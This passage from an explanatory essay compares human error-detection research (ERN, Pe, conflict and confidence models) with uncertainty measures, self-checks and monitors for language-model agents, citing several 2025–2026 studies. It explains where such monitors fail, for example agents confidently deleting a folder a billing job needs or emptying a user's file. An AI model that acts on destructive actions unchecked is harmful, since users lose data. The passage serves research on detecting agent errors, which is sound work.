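Yeung and colleagues also tested whether conflict alone was enough to detect errors in the simulation. Their detector added up the conflict after each response and raised an alarm if the total crossed a threshold. With the network set to favour accuracy over speed, the detector caught 75 percent of errors at one threshold and wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of correct responses. Because only 90 of every 1,000 responses were errors, 41 of every 109 alarms were false. Waiting about 100 milliseconds before measuring gave the leftover conflict on correct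 trials time to fade. The detector could then catch 95 percent of errors, and fewer than 3 percent of its alarms were false. People in Rabbitt's experiments caught 80 to 95 percent of their errors, and 7 to 9 percent of their error reports were false. The simulation shows that conflict could support error detection this good, but not that people rely on it.

### The evidence on timing

The model predicts that conflict should come before the response on correct trials and after it on error trials. To test this, Yeung and colleagues recorded the EEG of 16 students doing a flanker task with arrows. The students got 18.7 percent of the mismatched rows wrong and 2.1 percent of the matching ones. On correct trials, mismatched rows produced a larger dip in voltage than matching rows. This difference, an effect on a signal known as the N2, was greatest 88 milliseconds before the key press. The ERN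 peaked 56 milliseconds after a wrong key press. The two peaks were 144 milliseconds apart, the same gap as in the simulation, and both signals were strongest over the same part of the scalp. However, the simulation underestimated how much larger the ERN was than the N2 and made both signals last too long.

This timing explains why critics of the conflict account found no ERN-like signal after correct responses to mismatched rows, where conflict should be high. In the model, that conflict comes before the response. Other researchers had found a larger ERN after errors on matching rows than on mismatched ones, which also seemed to contradict the account. The simulation reproduced this result, because the correct response builds up faster after an error when all the letters point to it.

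However, a smaller ERN-like dip, the correct-related negativity (CRN), also follows correct responses. It is harder to explain with the model because the simulation has almost no conflict at that point in a correct trial. Yeung and colleagues acknowledged this, and suggested that the dip might reflect an evaluation of the response's timing, or contamination from the brain's reaction to the stimulus. Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2022) review the evidence in *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN*. The CRN became visible in healthy people once researchers used a mathematical transformation that reduces the overlap between signals from different brain areas. Vidal and colleagues reject contamination because the dip stays aligned with the response whether people respond quickly or slowly. It is also just as large in tasks with only one possible response.

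The CRN is a problem for the standard conflict model if it is a small ERN, but not if it comes from a different process. Vidal and colleagues favour a single process because the transformed signals have the same distribution on the scalp and both grow when people have to rate their own responses. But LoTemplio and colleagues describe two studies in which harder tasks shrank the ERN and enlarged the CRN, which suggests separate processes. They conclude that conflict monitoring and error detection may both contribute.

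Evidence from brain damage also fits the theory poorly. Vassena, Holroyd and Alexander (2017), in *Computational Models of Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, note that damage to the region that supposedly monitors conflict doesn't consistently impair the adjustments in behavior that should follow conflict. The conflict model explains the timing of the main signals well, but its claim about what the ERN measures remains unsettled. An engineer can test whether competition between outputs predicts errors in an AI agent without settling that dispute.

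### Measures of uncertainty

If p(x) is the probability that a language model gives to a possible next token x, there are several ways to measure how strongly the options compete:

entropy = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

margin = p₁ − p₂

disagreement = 1 − Σ p(x)²

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. The margin is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, so a small margin means the two compete closely. Disagreement is the chance that two independent samples differ. The table compares two cases in which only two tokens have any probability.

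| Measure | Probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 | Probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Margin | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Disagreement | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Disagreement, 1 − Σ p(x)², is mathematically very close to response conflict. Because the probabilities add up to 1, it equals the sum of p(x) × p(y) over all pairs of different options, counted in both orders. This is the conflict formula with probabilities as activations and every weight set to −1.

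Unlike a language model's token probabilities, response activations don't have to add up to 1. Two responses with activations of 0.05 produce almost no conflict, and two with activations of 0.9 produce a lot. A language model choosing between two equally matched tokens gives each a probability of 0.5, whether both are well supported or both are poorly supported.

An action usually takes many tokens, so a monitor has to combine their scores. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection in robots, includes both the average and the maximum token entropy among its measures. Averaging can hide uncertainty about a single important token. For example, if 19 tokens of a command each have an entropy of 0.01 and one, perhaps the folder's name, has 0.69, the average is only 0.04 while the maximum is 0.69.

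Token measures also count differences in wording that don't affect the action. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 for answers in ordinary language, was an attempt to fix this. The method samples several outputs, groups those with the same meaning, and computes entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of samples in group c (or their share of the probability). Suppose that of ten sampled commands, six delete a folder, three delete the same folder using slightly different syntax, and one moves it to another disk. Treating these as three different outputs gives an entropy of 0.90. Grouping the nine deletions together gives 0.33.

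### How well uncertainty predicts wrong actions

Single tool calls are the easiest case to test. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, gave eight open models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters requests that required one or more function calls, and compared each model's calls with the correct ones. Across all these tasks, the total log-probability of the tokens predicted which calls were correct with a mean AUROC of 0.76. Semantic entropy over ten samples reached 0.72, or 0.74 when the researchers ignored the order of a function's arguments.

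Sampling helped so little because the models rarely gave alternatives much probability. The average token probability was 0.97 in their calls, compared with 0.71 when the same models answered questions in ordinary language. In one case, a model added the argument year=1882, which did not belong in the call. The sampled calls all had the same meaning as the wrong one, so comparing them could not expose the error. The probabilities dipped slightly, however, at the tokens connected with the mistake.

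An AUROC of 0.76 can still be useful. On tasks that involved choosing among several functions and making several calls, refusing to run the most uncertain 30 percent raised accuracy from 79 to 86 percent. The uncertainty measure excluded tokens that the syntax required. But 0.76 is far below human performance in the flanker task. Under the usual assumption of normal distributions, it corresponds to a d′ of about 1, compared with roughly 3.6 for the better participants in the experiment by Dumsky and colleagues. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, such a monitor would catch about 39 percent of wrong calls.

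Predicting the outcome of a whole task is often harder. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on simulated customer service in retail and telecoms. Token likelihood and entropy, averaged over each run, predicted failure with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66, so in some cases they did no better than guessing.

The timing of a warning also matters. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed five open models through long web research tasks. None of the signals they tracked had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 after 90 percent of the steps. This is probably because agents often abandon a line of search, so doubts about an early idea reveal little about the final answer. On one benchmark, 87 percent of runs contained at least one detectable change of direction. Stated confidence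 became much more informative at the very end, as the next section describes. Waiting until then is reasonable for an agent that only reads web pages, but an agent that deletes files may already have done damage.

Better results come from comparing what an agent does across repeated runs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, ran each task ten times and matched up the moments when different runs were in the same situation. At each such point they calculated

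consistency = pairs of runs that took the same action ÷ all pairs of runs

In one household task, five runs began by looking around and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 20 had the same first action, so consistency at that step was 0.44. The task's score was the average consistency across situations, with more weight on those that more runs had visited. Across three models and three benchmarks, this score predicted with a mean AUROC of 0.81 whether at least half the runs would succeed.

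All ten runs of that household task succeeded, though, so the disagreement at the start reflected two acceptable ways to begin. AUROCs were only 0.64 to 0.72 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, where the opposite problem appeared. Some tasks failed in every run even though the agent behaved very consistently. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because nearly every run follows the same sequence of searching, clicking a product, choosing options and buying.

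Each repeated run also requires a fresh copy of the environment. An agent on a live server can't delete a folder ten times to see whether it would do so consistently. It could sample ten next actions without running them, but this would measure disagreement about only the next step.

Scores for individual steps are hard to combine into a score for the whole task. If each of ten steps has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 percent if errors are independent, but 95 percent if they always occur together. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that errors at different steps were linked in real runs of up to 50 steps. They also found overconfidence late in the runs that didn't show up when they averaged over runs of different lengths.

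These scores concern wrong calls, wrong answers and failed tasks, without separating out side effects. If a test checks only whether the agent reached its goal, a measure could predict the test's results perfectly and still miss every side effect.

### Confident actions with harmful effects

The conflict model assumes that a person continues to process the situation after responding. A language model doesn't necessarily do this. After it writes a tool call, the probabilities it computes are for what to write next. It can reconsider, as the changes of direction in the research tasks show, but only if something leads it to.

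Tool results don't reliably have that effect. *AlphaDiana* (2026) measured token entropy in two models as they worked on difficult maths and science questions. Entropy often fell after a tool returned its result, whether the final answer was right or wrong, and some long runs with wrong answers had low entropy throughout. In the disk-space example, the success message might well lower entropy too.

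Software can force some continued processing. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), researchers paused a model after each step of its written reasoning, sampled five possible answers and calculated their entropy. Accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points when they kept only the 74 percent of cases in which entropy fell steadily. Measuring entropy at each step is closer to the flanker task, because it tracks how competition between answers changes over time. But the new samples draw on the same text, so they can't add a fact that the agent never looked up.

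Uncertainty about what to write also differs from uncertainty about what will happen. *Tools in the Loop* (2025) tries to account for the outside world by adding the tool's uncertainty to the model's, but it assumes the tool's uncertainty is already known. When an agent deletes a folder, the important uncertainty is about which programs depend on it, and the delete command doesn't return that information.

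Suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.97 to deleting the folder, 0.02 to asking the user and 0.01 to compressing the files. The entropy over these actions is 0.15 and the margin is 0.95, so almost any threshold would allow the deletion. In the conflict model's terms, no alternative was active enough to compete. Now suppose the agent had opened the folder and seen a file named "billing-input". The probabilities might become 0.5 for deleting, 0.4 for checking what uses the file and 0.1 for asking. The entropy would rise to 0.94 and the margin would fall to 0.10, which could reasonably trigger a pause. These values would change because the agent had seen a reason to hesitate, while the method of measuring uncertainty stayed the same.

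Missing information often doesn't create that hesitation. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that agents sometimes kept acting when the researchers withheld decisive evidence, and that they responded more to a conflicting claim from the requester than to missing evidence alone. Even a contradiction in the trajectory may not affect the next action. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026), some faulty tool results conflicted with a correct value the agent had already received. The model assigned these results a noticeably low likelihood, but its probabilities for the next action barely changed. Another kind of inconsistent result didn't have a clearly unusual likelihood, but it often shifted the most probable next action towards one that would change stored data. A monitor that tracked only the likelihood of tool results, or only the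 next-action probabilities, would have missed some of the faults.

Uncertainty is a more promising signal when the trajectory already contains competing options, as in the ambiguous SABench tasks where two emails fit the user's description. If the model's samples differ on which email to select, the agent has a good reason to ask which one the user meant. But even if every sample selects the first email, the user may have meant the second. It therefore makes sense for the agent to ask or check when uncertainty is high, but low uncertainty is a poor reason to skip that step before an action the agent can't undo.

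## A second evaluation after the choice, and self-verification

A language model can assign as high a probability to a wrong command as to a right one. People would have a similar problem if their confidence came only from the evidence they used to choose. They might feel unsure, but they could never conclude that the other choice was better. To detect an error, a person or a model needs a second evaluation that can disagree with the first.

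### Why one signal is not enough

Fleming and Daw (2017) show this in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* with a mathematical model of a simple task. An object moves left or right, and a person presses the matching key. The true direction, d, is −1 for left and 1 for right. The person's brain has only a noisy signal, X_act, which is d plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The person presses the right key if X_act is above 0 and the left key otherwise.

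Confidence here means the probability that the choice was correct. In a first-order model, the person judges this from X_act too. If both directions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 |X_act| / σ²))

Because |X_act| is never negative, confidence never falls below 0.5. Suppose σ is 1 and the object moves right, but noise makes X_act −0.2. The person wrongly presses left, with a confidence of 0.60. If X_act were closer to 0, confidence would be closer to 0.5, but once X_act passed 0, the person would press right instead.

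A language model chooses among many options, so its most probable answer might have a probability of only 0.3. The model could then treat that answer as probably wrong but have no reason to prefer another, because every alternative would be even less probable.

### Evidence that builds up after the response

One remedy is to let more evidence arrive after the choice. Confidence then depends on X_act + X_new, where X_new is the later evidence. If X_new is 1.0 in the example above, the total is 0.8, which points to the right. Confidence in the left key press falls from 0.60 to 0.17, and the person can report an error.

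The later evidence can come from continued processing of something the person has already seen. *Error awareness as evidence accumulation* (Steinhauser and Yeung, 2012) describes an account of this kind that goes back to Rabbitt. In this account, the brain keeps processing the stimulus after a wrong key press until the correct response also reaches the threshold for action. This internal correction is the evidence of an error, whereas in the conflict model the evidence is the overlap between the two responses. Rabbitt also introduced the standard test of error awareness, in which people press an extra key whenever they think they have made an error. When Steinhauser and colleagues fitted a model of Rabbitt's account to behavioral data, only about 60 percent of internal corrections led to an error report, which suggests that people can work out the right response without noticing that they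 made the wrong one.

Both accounts oddly predict that people will report a smaller share of their errors when they have more time to respond. With less time pressure, people wait for stronger evidence before pressing a key. If they press the wrong one, the wrong response has a larger lead, so the correct response takes longer to catch up.

Steinhauser and Yeung tested this with 18 people, who judged which of two boxes was brighter and then had one second to report an error.

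| | High time pressure | Low time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses | 33.1% | 21.5% |
| Errors reported | 81.7% | 76.6% |
| Correct responses reported as errors | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| d′ | 3.23 | 3.15 |
| Average Pe after errors | 1.81 microvolts | 1.25 microvolts |

The drop in reported errors was not quite statistically significant, and d′ barely changed, so the behavioral support for the prediction is weak. The Pe, the slower scalp signal that tracks awareness of an error, was clearly smaller under low pressure, even among the errors that people reported. The ERN did not differ significantly. On single trials, a classifier using brain activity from the Pe's time range distinguished errors from correct responses with an AUROC of only 0.61, but its score helped predict which errors people would report.

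These results fit the view that the Pe reflects accumulated evidence of an error rather than the decision to report one. An earlier experiment by the same researchers supports this view more directly. When they gave people a reason to report errors sparingly, people reported fewer errors, but the average Pe did not fall.

*Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* (Murphy, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) tracked this evidence as it built up, using EEG recordings from 28 people who saw a series of colour words. The participants had to press a button when a word didn't match the colour of its letters, and hold back when it did match or when the same word appeared twice in a row. If they pressed by mistake, they had to press a second button as soon as they noticed. They reported 68 percent of these errors.

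In Murphy and colleagues' study, a signal over the middle and back of the scalp rose before the first button press and reached about the same height each time. After errors that people went on to report, it rose again and reached a fixed level just before the report. The steeper this second rise, the sooner the report came. After correct presses and unnoticed errors, the signal faded. Murphy and colleagues identify the second rise with what other researchers call the Pe.

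The typical report came more than half a second after the word had disappeared, so the screen was no longer supplying evidence. Part of the input seems to have come from the medial frontal cortex, which researchers associate with conflict and the ERN. Slow brain waves over this region were stronger for errors that people later reported, and they began to predict the speed of the report about 350 milliseconds before the signal further back did. In 12 other participants, both signals also appeared in blocks where they weren't asked to report errors, which suggests that the brain gathers this evidence without instructions.

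### The second-order model

Fleming and Daw's more general remedy gives the person two internal signals: X_act, which determines the choice, and X_conf, which informs the evaluation. Both are noisy versions of the true direction, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The evaluator can't observe X_act directly but does know which key the person pressed, a. It combines the two pieces of evidence as follows:

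P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(X_conf | d) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The same calculation would apply to judging someone else's choice. An observer would have their own view of the object, see which key the other person pressed, and know roughly how reliable that person was.

For example, a person has pressed left, and X_conf is 1, which suggests that the object moved right. Both signals have a standard deviation of 1 and ρ is 0.6, as in one of Fleming and Daw's simulations.

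- A value of 1 for X_conf is the most likely one if the object moved right, and only 0.135 times as likely if it moved left. From X_conf alone, the probability of right would be 0.88.
- The evaluator then estimates how likely a left key press was in each case. If the object moved right, X_act would be centred on 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and would fall below 0 with a probability of 0.106. If the object moved left, X_act would be centred on 0.2 and fall below 0 with a probability of 0.401.
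- Multiplying gives 1 × 0.106 = 0.106 for right and 0.135 × 0.401 = 0.054 for left. Confidence in the left key press is 0.054 / (0.106 + 0.054) = 0.34.

The evaluator concludes that the key press was probably wrong. If X_conf were 0.5, confidence would be 0.51 and the evaluator would narrowly accept the choice, even though X_conf pointed the other way. The key press also counts as evidence, because the person usually gets the direction right. If X_conf were 0, which gives no information about the direction, confidence would still be 0.69.

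The second signal is most useful when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. The next table shows the share of errors where confidence falls below 0.5, when both standard deviations are still 1 and the person is right 84 percent of the time.

| Correlation between the signals (ρ) | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

When the correlation between the two signals is 1, they are identical and the model becomes first-order again. This suggests that an AI agent's check should use different information from the original reasoning, or process the same information differently, because a check that repeats that reasoning will tend to repeat its errors. A less noisy X_conf would also help.

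The model makes the unusual prediction that people should judge their accuracy better after choosing than before, because the choice itself is informative. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment that found this. The model doesn't specify how the brain performs the calculation, and it covers only choices between two options.

### A second-order signal in language models

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for a signal like this in two open models. They first gave Google's Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions. The model gave a short answer to each without reasoning and chose one of ten confidence levels. In a new prompt, it saw the question and its answer and wrote Y or N for whether the answer was correct. It then answered the question again with its verdict in view. The model had always written the most probable token at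 each step of its first answer, so any improvement couldn't come from luck in random sampling.

Gemma endorsed 98 percent of its correct answers, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. As an error monitor, it had a hit rate of 32 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. Its d′ was 1.67, so it could distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but its criterion for flagging an error was very strict. People in the brightness task had a similar false-alarm rate and caught about 80 percent of their errors. However, they worked under time pressure, and haste probably caused many of their errors. Gemma's errors were more like mistakes, since it often lacked the knowledge to answer correctly.

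Accuracy rose from 75.5 percent on the first answer to 79.2 percent on the second. Gemma changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27 percent of the wrong answers it had endorsed. In both groups, only about a third of the new answers were correct.

Kumaran and colleagues also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations at the line break right after the answer. A model's activations at one token can't depend on later tokens, so these activations couldn't reflect the later request to verify. The AUROCs below measure how well each signal predicted four things.

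| What the signal had to predict | Token log-probability | Stated confidence | Best combination of the two with other observable signals | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first answer was correct | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Gemma's verdict (Y or N) on any answer | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Gemma's verdict on wrong answers only | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether Gemma had fixed a wrong answer that it changed | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

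The 0.99 means that the probe almost perfectly predicted what Gemma would write when asked to verify its answer. But Gemma endorsed 68 percent of its own errors, so a monitor that copied Gemma's verdicts exactly would miss those errors too.

Stated confidence predicted the verdict much better than log-probability did. This suggests that the verdict depends on something other than how readily the model produced the answer, which is good evidence for a second-order signal. But stated confidence was no better than log-probability at predicting whether the answer was correct. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the second signal is partly independent of the first, but it may be just as noisy.

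To test whether the activations after the answer affect the verdict, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. This reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09 in a sample of 1,000 questions. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in one layer, brought d′ back up to 0.89. Removing the information at the line break while leaving everything else intact changed nothing. Removing it from the last token of the answer did severe damage, and removing it from both places did even more in some layers. The evaluation therefore seems to exist in at least two places, either of which can partly support the verdict.

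The other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave broadly the same results. Its d′ was 1.63, it endorsed half of its wrong answers, and reviewing them raised its accuracy from 58.5 to 63.2 percent.

Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that it hadn't written. It accepted 31 percent of plausible wrong answers supplied by another model, compared with 59 percent of its own wrong answers to the same set of questions. Gemma could answer most of those questions correctly, which would have made the supplied answers easier to reject, so the difference may not reflect a bias towards its own work.

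### Stated confidence during reasoning

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether models notice errors while they are still working. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems in numbered steps. After each step, they wrote percentages for their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was correct. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared the attempts with reference solutions and located the first wrong step in 2,017 of them. In a separate test on 100 solutions with known errors, Claude found the exact step in 85.

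At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence in that step was between 95.3 and 99.9 percent. Their confidence in the solution so far was almost the same. It fell by 10 points or more at fewer than 9 percent of errors for Llama 3.1 8B and fewer than 2 percent for the other three models.

Theron calculated how well the model's low confidence ratings distinguished steps at or after the first error from earlier steps. Among steps with the same number, the AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.56. Across all steps, the step number alone scored about 0.7, because later steps are more likely to follow an error. The step number would therefore tell an agent's developer more about whether an error had occurred than the model's ratings would.

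The models did respond when Theron introduced doubt. Theron cut off each attempt just after the first wrong step, set both ratings to either 95 or 10 percent, and let the model continue. The 10 percent rating raised the share of correct final answers by 4 to 23 points. The table shows the results when the instructions also told the model to re-examine its work if the rating fell below 50 percent.

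| Model | Correct in the end after a wrong step: rated 95% / 10% | Correct in the end after a correct step: rated 95% / 10% | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% / 38.0% | 89.8% / 84.0% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% / 32.5% | 76.2% / 53.4% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% / 9.4% | 69.3% / 58.3% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% / 38.5% | 90.3% / 81.2% | 21% |

Doubt also did harm by leading the models to abandon sound reasoning. After a 10 percent rating, Llama reconsidered its work in 92 percent of continuations, whether the step was wrong or right. It was following the instruction, but its reaction showed no sign that it could tell wrong steps from right ones.

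The last column shows how often a monitor's alarms must be correct before injecting doubt helps more than it hurts:

break-even precision = loss on correct steps / (gain on wrong steps + loss on correct steps)

For Llama, this is 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or 59 percent. Phi-4's low figure is less certain, because it comes from only 25 problems and the loss on correct steps was not statistically significant. A monitor that checks every step also has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per step, only 77 percent of solutions with five correct steps would avoid a false alarm on those steps.

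### How far the two results conflict

Kumaran and colleagues found a useful signal of error, and Theron found almost none. Both tested Qwen 2.5 7B, so the difference isn't simply due to the models. Qwen flagged half of its wrong trivia answers, but its average confidence at the first wrong step of a math problem was 95 percent.

Timing is one likely reason. The trivia verdict came after a finished answer, in a prompt that asked only whether the answer was correct. In the mathematics experiment, the models rated each step and then had to continue from it. Theron suggests that a model may become committed to the step it has just written. Similarly, in the long web research tasks that Li and colleagues studied, stated confidence became much more informative only at the very end. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's confidence ratings still predicted correctness with an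 AUROC of 0.74 when it gave them in the same response as its trivia answers.

The choice of questions may also matter. Kumaran and colleagues mixed easy and obscure questions, so a model could score fairly well just by giving lower ratings to obscure topics. Theron kept only problems that a model solved between 15 and 85 percent of the time, which makes this strategy much less useful. Mathematics also requires a different kind of check, because finding a faulty step can mean redoing the calculation, while recognising a wrong capital city might take one remembered fact.

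Theron measured only the written percentages. The models' activations or token probabilities might have changed at the step containing the error without affecting the rating, just as Gemma's activations contained information missing from its stated confidence. Theron proposes showing a model its own unfinished solution in a fresh prompt, which would help distinguish commitment to the solution from an inability to check it.

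The two studies therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. In both, most errors went unflagged. For an agent, a separate check after a completed action is better supported than a running confidence score, but even that check missed between half and two-thirds of the wrong trivia answers.

### Locating one's own errors

Earlier research mostly asked whether models improve their answers by reviewing them, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. Results were mixed. As Kumaran and colleagues recount, Madaan and colleagues reported in 2023 that models improved their output by criticising and rewriting it, but Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Theron reports that Tyen and colleagues, also in 2024, found that models couldn't locate their reasoning errors but could correct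 them when told where they were.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, argue that the format of the reasoning was part of the problem. They tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS reasoning models, on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. The models wrote one complete step at a time. If an answer was wrong, the model received its numbered steps, tried to identify the first faulty one, and started again from the step before it.

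The researchers compared each choice with the earliest error that three stronger models had found. The larger models typically went back far enough to remove the first error in 60 to 80 percent of cases with separate steps, but in only 30 to 45 percent with ordinary continuous reasoning. Going back far enough made a correct new answer two to four times as likely. The three stronger models all agreed on the faulty step only 51 percent of the time, so the comparison between formats is more reliable than the exact percentages.

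In that experiment, the models were told that the answer was wrong. The results were much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether it was wrong. The researchers tried a single check and three ways of combining nine checks.

| Rule for flagging an answer | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 68% | 33% | 6.2% | 10.9% |
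| Any of nine checks | 95% | 69% | 8.1% | 21.4% |
| Most of nine checks | 70% | 30% | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| All nine checks | 35% | 5% | 3.5% | 6.0% |

Every rule made a larger share of the correct answers wrong than the share of wrong answers it fixed. Combining checks mainly moved the threshold for flagging an answer, as one would expect if checks by the same model tend to make the same errors. Gemma gained from its review partly because it reviewed each answer only once and flagged very few correct ones.

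With a simple safeguard, the models fixed more answers than they broke in most rounds. The software restored the original answer if a model flagged it but couldn't find a faulty step, or was still unsatisfied after the maximum number of attempts. These cases had previously caused much of the damage. An agent could similarly act on an alarm only if it can identify a specific faulty action, though a deleted folder is harder to restore than an old answer.

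None of these experiments measured self-checking in the strongest models of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to act on the same internal signal when they abandon a line of thought, but they didn't test this.

### What a second look can miss

In these experiments, the model checks answers against what it knows or has been given. Gemma could reject a wrong trivia answer if the right fact, or something close to it, was stored in the network. In mathematics, everything needed to find the error is in the problem and the solution. But an action on a real system can be wrong because of facts that are in neither the model nor the trajectory.

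In the disk-space example, rereading the trajectory wouldn't reveal that the billing program needs the folder. Similarly, in Murphy and colleagues' experiment, the brain continued to process a word after it had disappeared, but could use only what it had already taken in.

If d in Fleming and Daw's model now stands for whether deleting the folder is harmful or safe, X_conf is close to 0 because the evaluator has no evidence either way. A sensible evaluator would then fall back on the agent's usual reliability. With the settings from the worked case, its confidence would stay at 0.69, and even careful reasoning would give it no grounds for an alarm.

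A second evaluation is more likely to catch harm when the harm is visible in the text and the agent checks more than whether it completed the task. In the VeriHarm-Bench task where an agent's script emptied the user's source file, the script contained the line that emptied it. A model that reread the script and traced what it would do to each file could work out that the original content would be lost. For the billing folder, the agent would first have to find out which programs use it, for example by searching the server's scheduled jobs for the folder's name. If the agent found a billing job, it would have new evidence to use in the second evaluation.

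## Comparing the predicted result with the observed one

The result of an action gives an agent evidence it didn't have when it chose the action, but the result only looks wrong if the agent expected something else. Several models of the brain treat an error as a failed prediction, though they differ on whether the brain predicts sensations, how well things will go, or particular events. What a monitor predicts affects which errors it could catch.

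### Motor forward models

A forward model predicts the result of an action before the result arrives. In theories of movement, the brain sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy of it, called an efference copy. The forward model uses the copy to predict what the movement will feel like, and the brain compares the prediction with the actual sensation. If you reach for a cup and don't feel it when you expected to, the mismatch shows that something went wrong.

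The comparison also helps people separate changes they caused from changes with other causes. Most sensations from your own movements are unimportant, so the brain can dampen those that match the prediction and respond more strongly to the rest. *Why can't you tickle yourself?* (2000) gives this dampening as the reason. In the experiments it reviews, the dampening weakened as the actual touch differed more from the predicted one.

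This is the favoured explanation of the dampening, but some researchers dispute it. *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences* argues that people's judgements generally tend towards the average, and that this could explain how they perceive the results of their own actions. The dispute is about how strong a sensation feels, so an engineer could build a predict-and-compare monitor whichever side is right.

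However, the forward model's rule for assigning causes would work badly for side effects. Under this rule, a change is attributed to the person if they predicted it and to an outside cause if they didn't. Suppose an agent moves a meeting and the calendar software automatically emails six guests. If the agent didn't predict the emails, it would attribute them to an outside cause, even though its own command triggered them. Because the rule would fail for any side effect the agent hadn't foreseen, the agent needs separate evidence about what caused a change.

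### Results that are worse than expected

In 2002, Holroyd and Coles, in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, proposed that the ERN reflects a signal that events are going worse than expected. They based the theory on temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward lies ahead, and computes an error whenever events change that estimate:

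δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ − Vₜ₋₁

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, Vₜ is the new estimate and Vₜ₋₁ is the previous one. The factor γ can discount later rewards, but Holroyd and Coles set it to 1, so it has no effect. They also added a small random term to imitate the variability of the ERN. A negative δ means things have turned out worse than expected. In the theory, neurons that release dopamine carry this signal to the anterior cingulate cortex, which uses it to learn which of several competing systems should control movement.

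For example, a person sees a picture and learns by trial and error which of two buttons earns a cent and which loses one. A gain counts as +1 and a loss as −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the value of the picture stays at 0 and nothing of value follows the feedback. On the first wrong press, V is 0 before and after the press, so δ is 0. The bad feedback then gives δ = −1 + 0 − 0 = −1. With the simulation's learning rate of 0.2, the value of that press falls to −0.2. The table shows what happens as the person repeats the error.

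| Wrong press | Value of the press beforehand | δ at the press | δ at the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Second | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Eleventh | −0.89 | −0.89 | −0.11 |

At first, the person finds out about the error from the feedback. Later, the press itself indicates the error, and the feedback adds little information. The theory therefore predicts that the ERN will move from the feedback to the response as people learn.

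Holroyd and Coles tested this with 15 people, who learned new sets of six pictures in blocks of 300 trials. Two pictures in each set had a fixed correct button. For these, the ERN averaged 6.4 microvolts after the press and only 1.5 after the feedback, and the response to the press grew relative to the response to feedback during each block. For two other pictures, the feedback was random, so participants couldn't predict the outcome from the button they pressed. For these pictures, the ERN was 0.4 microvolts after the press and 4.1 after the feedback.

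The simulation matched the participants' results less well for the remaining two pictures. One always led to a gain and the other to a loss, whichever button the person pressed. Once people had learned this, neither the press nor the feedback should have provided new information, and in the simulation both signals fell almost to zero. In the participants, they were still 3.1 and 1.5 microvolts at the end of the blocks.

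A monitor of this kind also has to be fast enough to produce the ERN. Holroyd, Yeung and colleagues, in *A Mechanism for Error Detection in Speeded Response Time Tasks* (2005), added one to a simulation of a flanker task. The monitor continuously tracks which stimulus is present and which response is becoming active. It assigns a negative value to wrong combinations, such as a central H with the key for S, and raises an error signal as soon as one appears, without first working out the correct response.

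The agent does need to know which combinations are bad. An agent that has often been thanked for deleting old folders would give a high value to deleting another one. When the free space went up, the result would be about as good as expected, so δ would be close to 0. If a program that depended on the folder failed, the failure would change δ only if it affected the reward or the agent's estimate of the reward.

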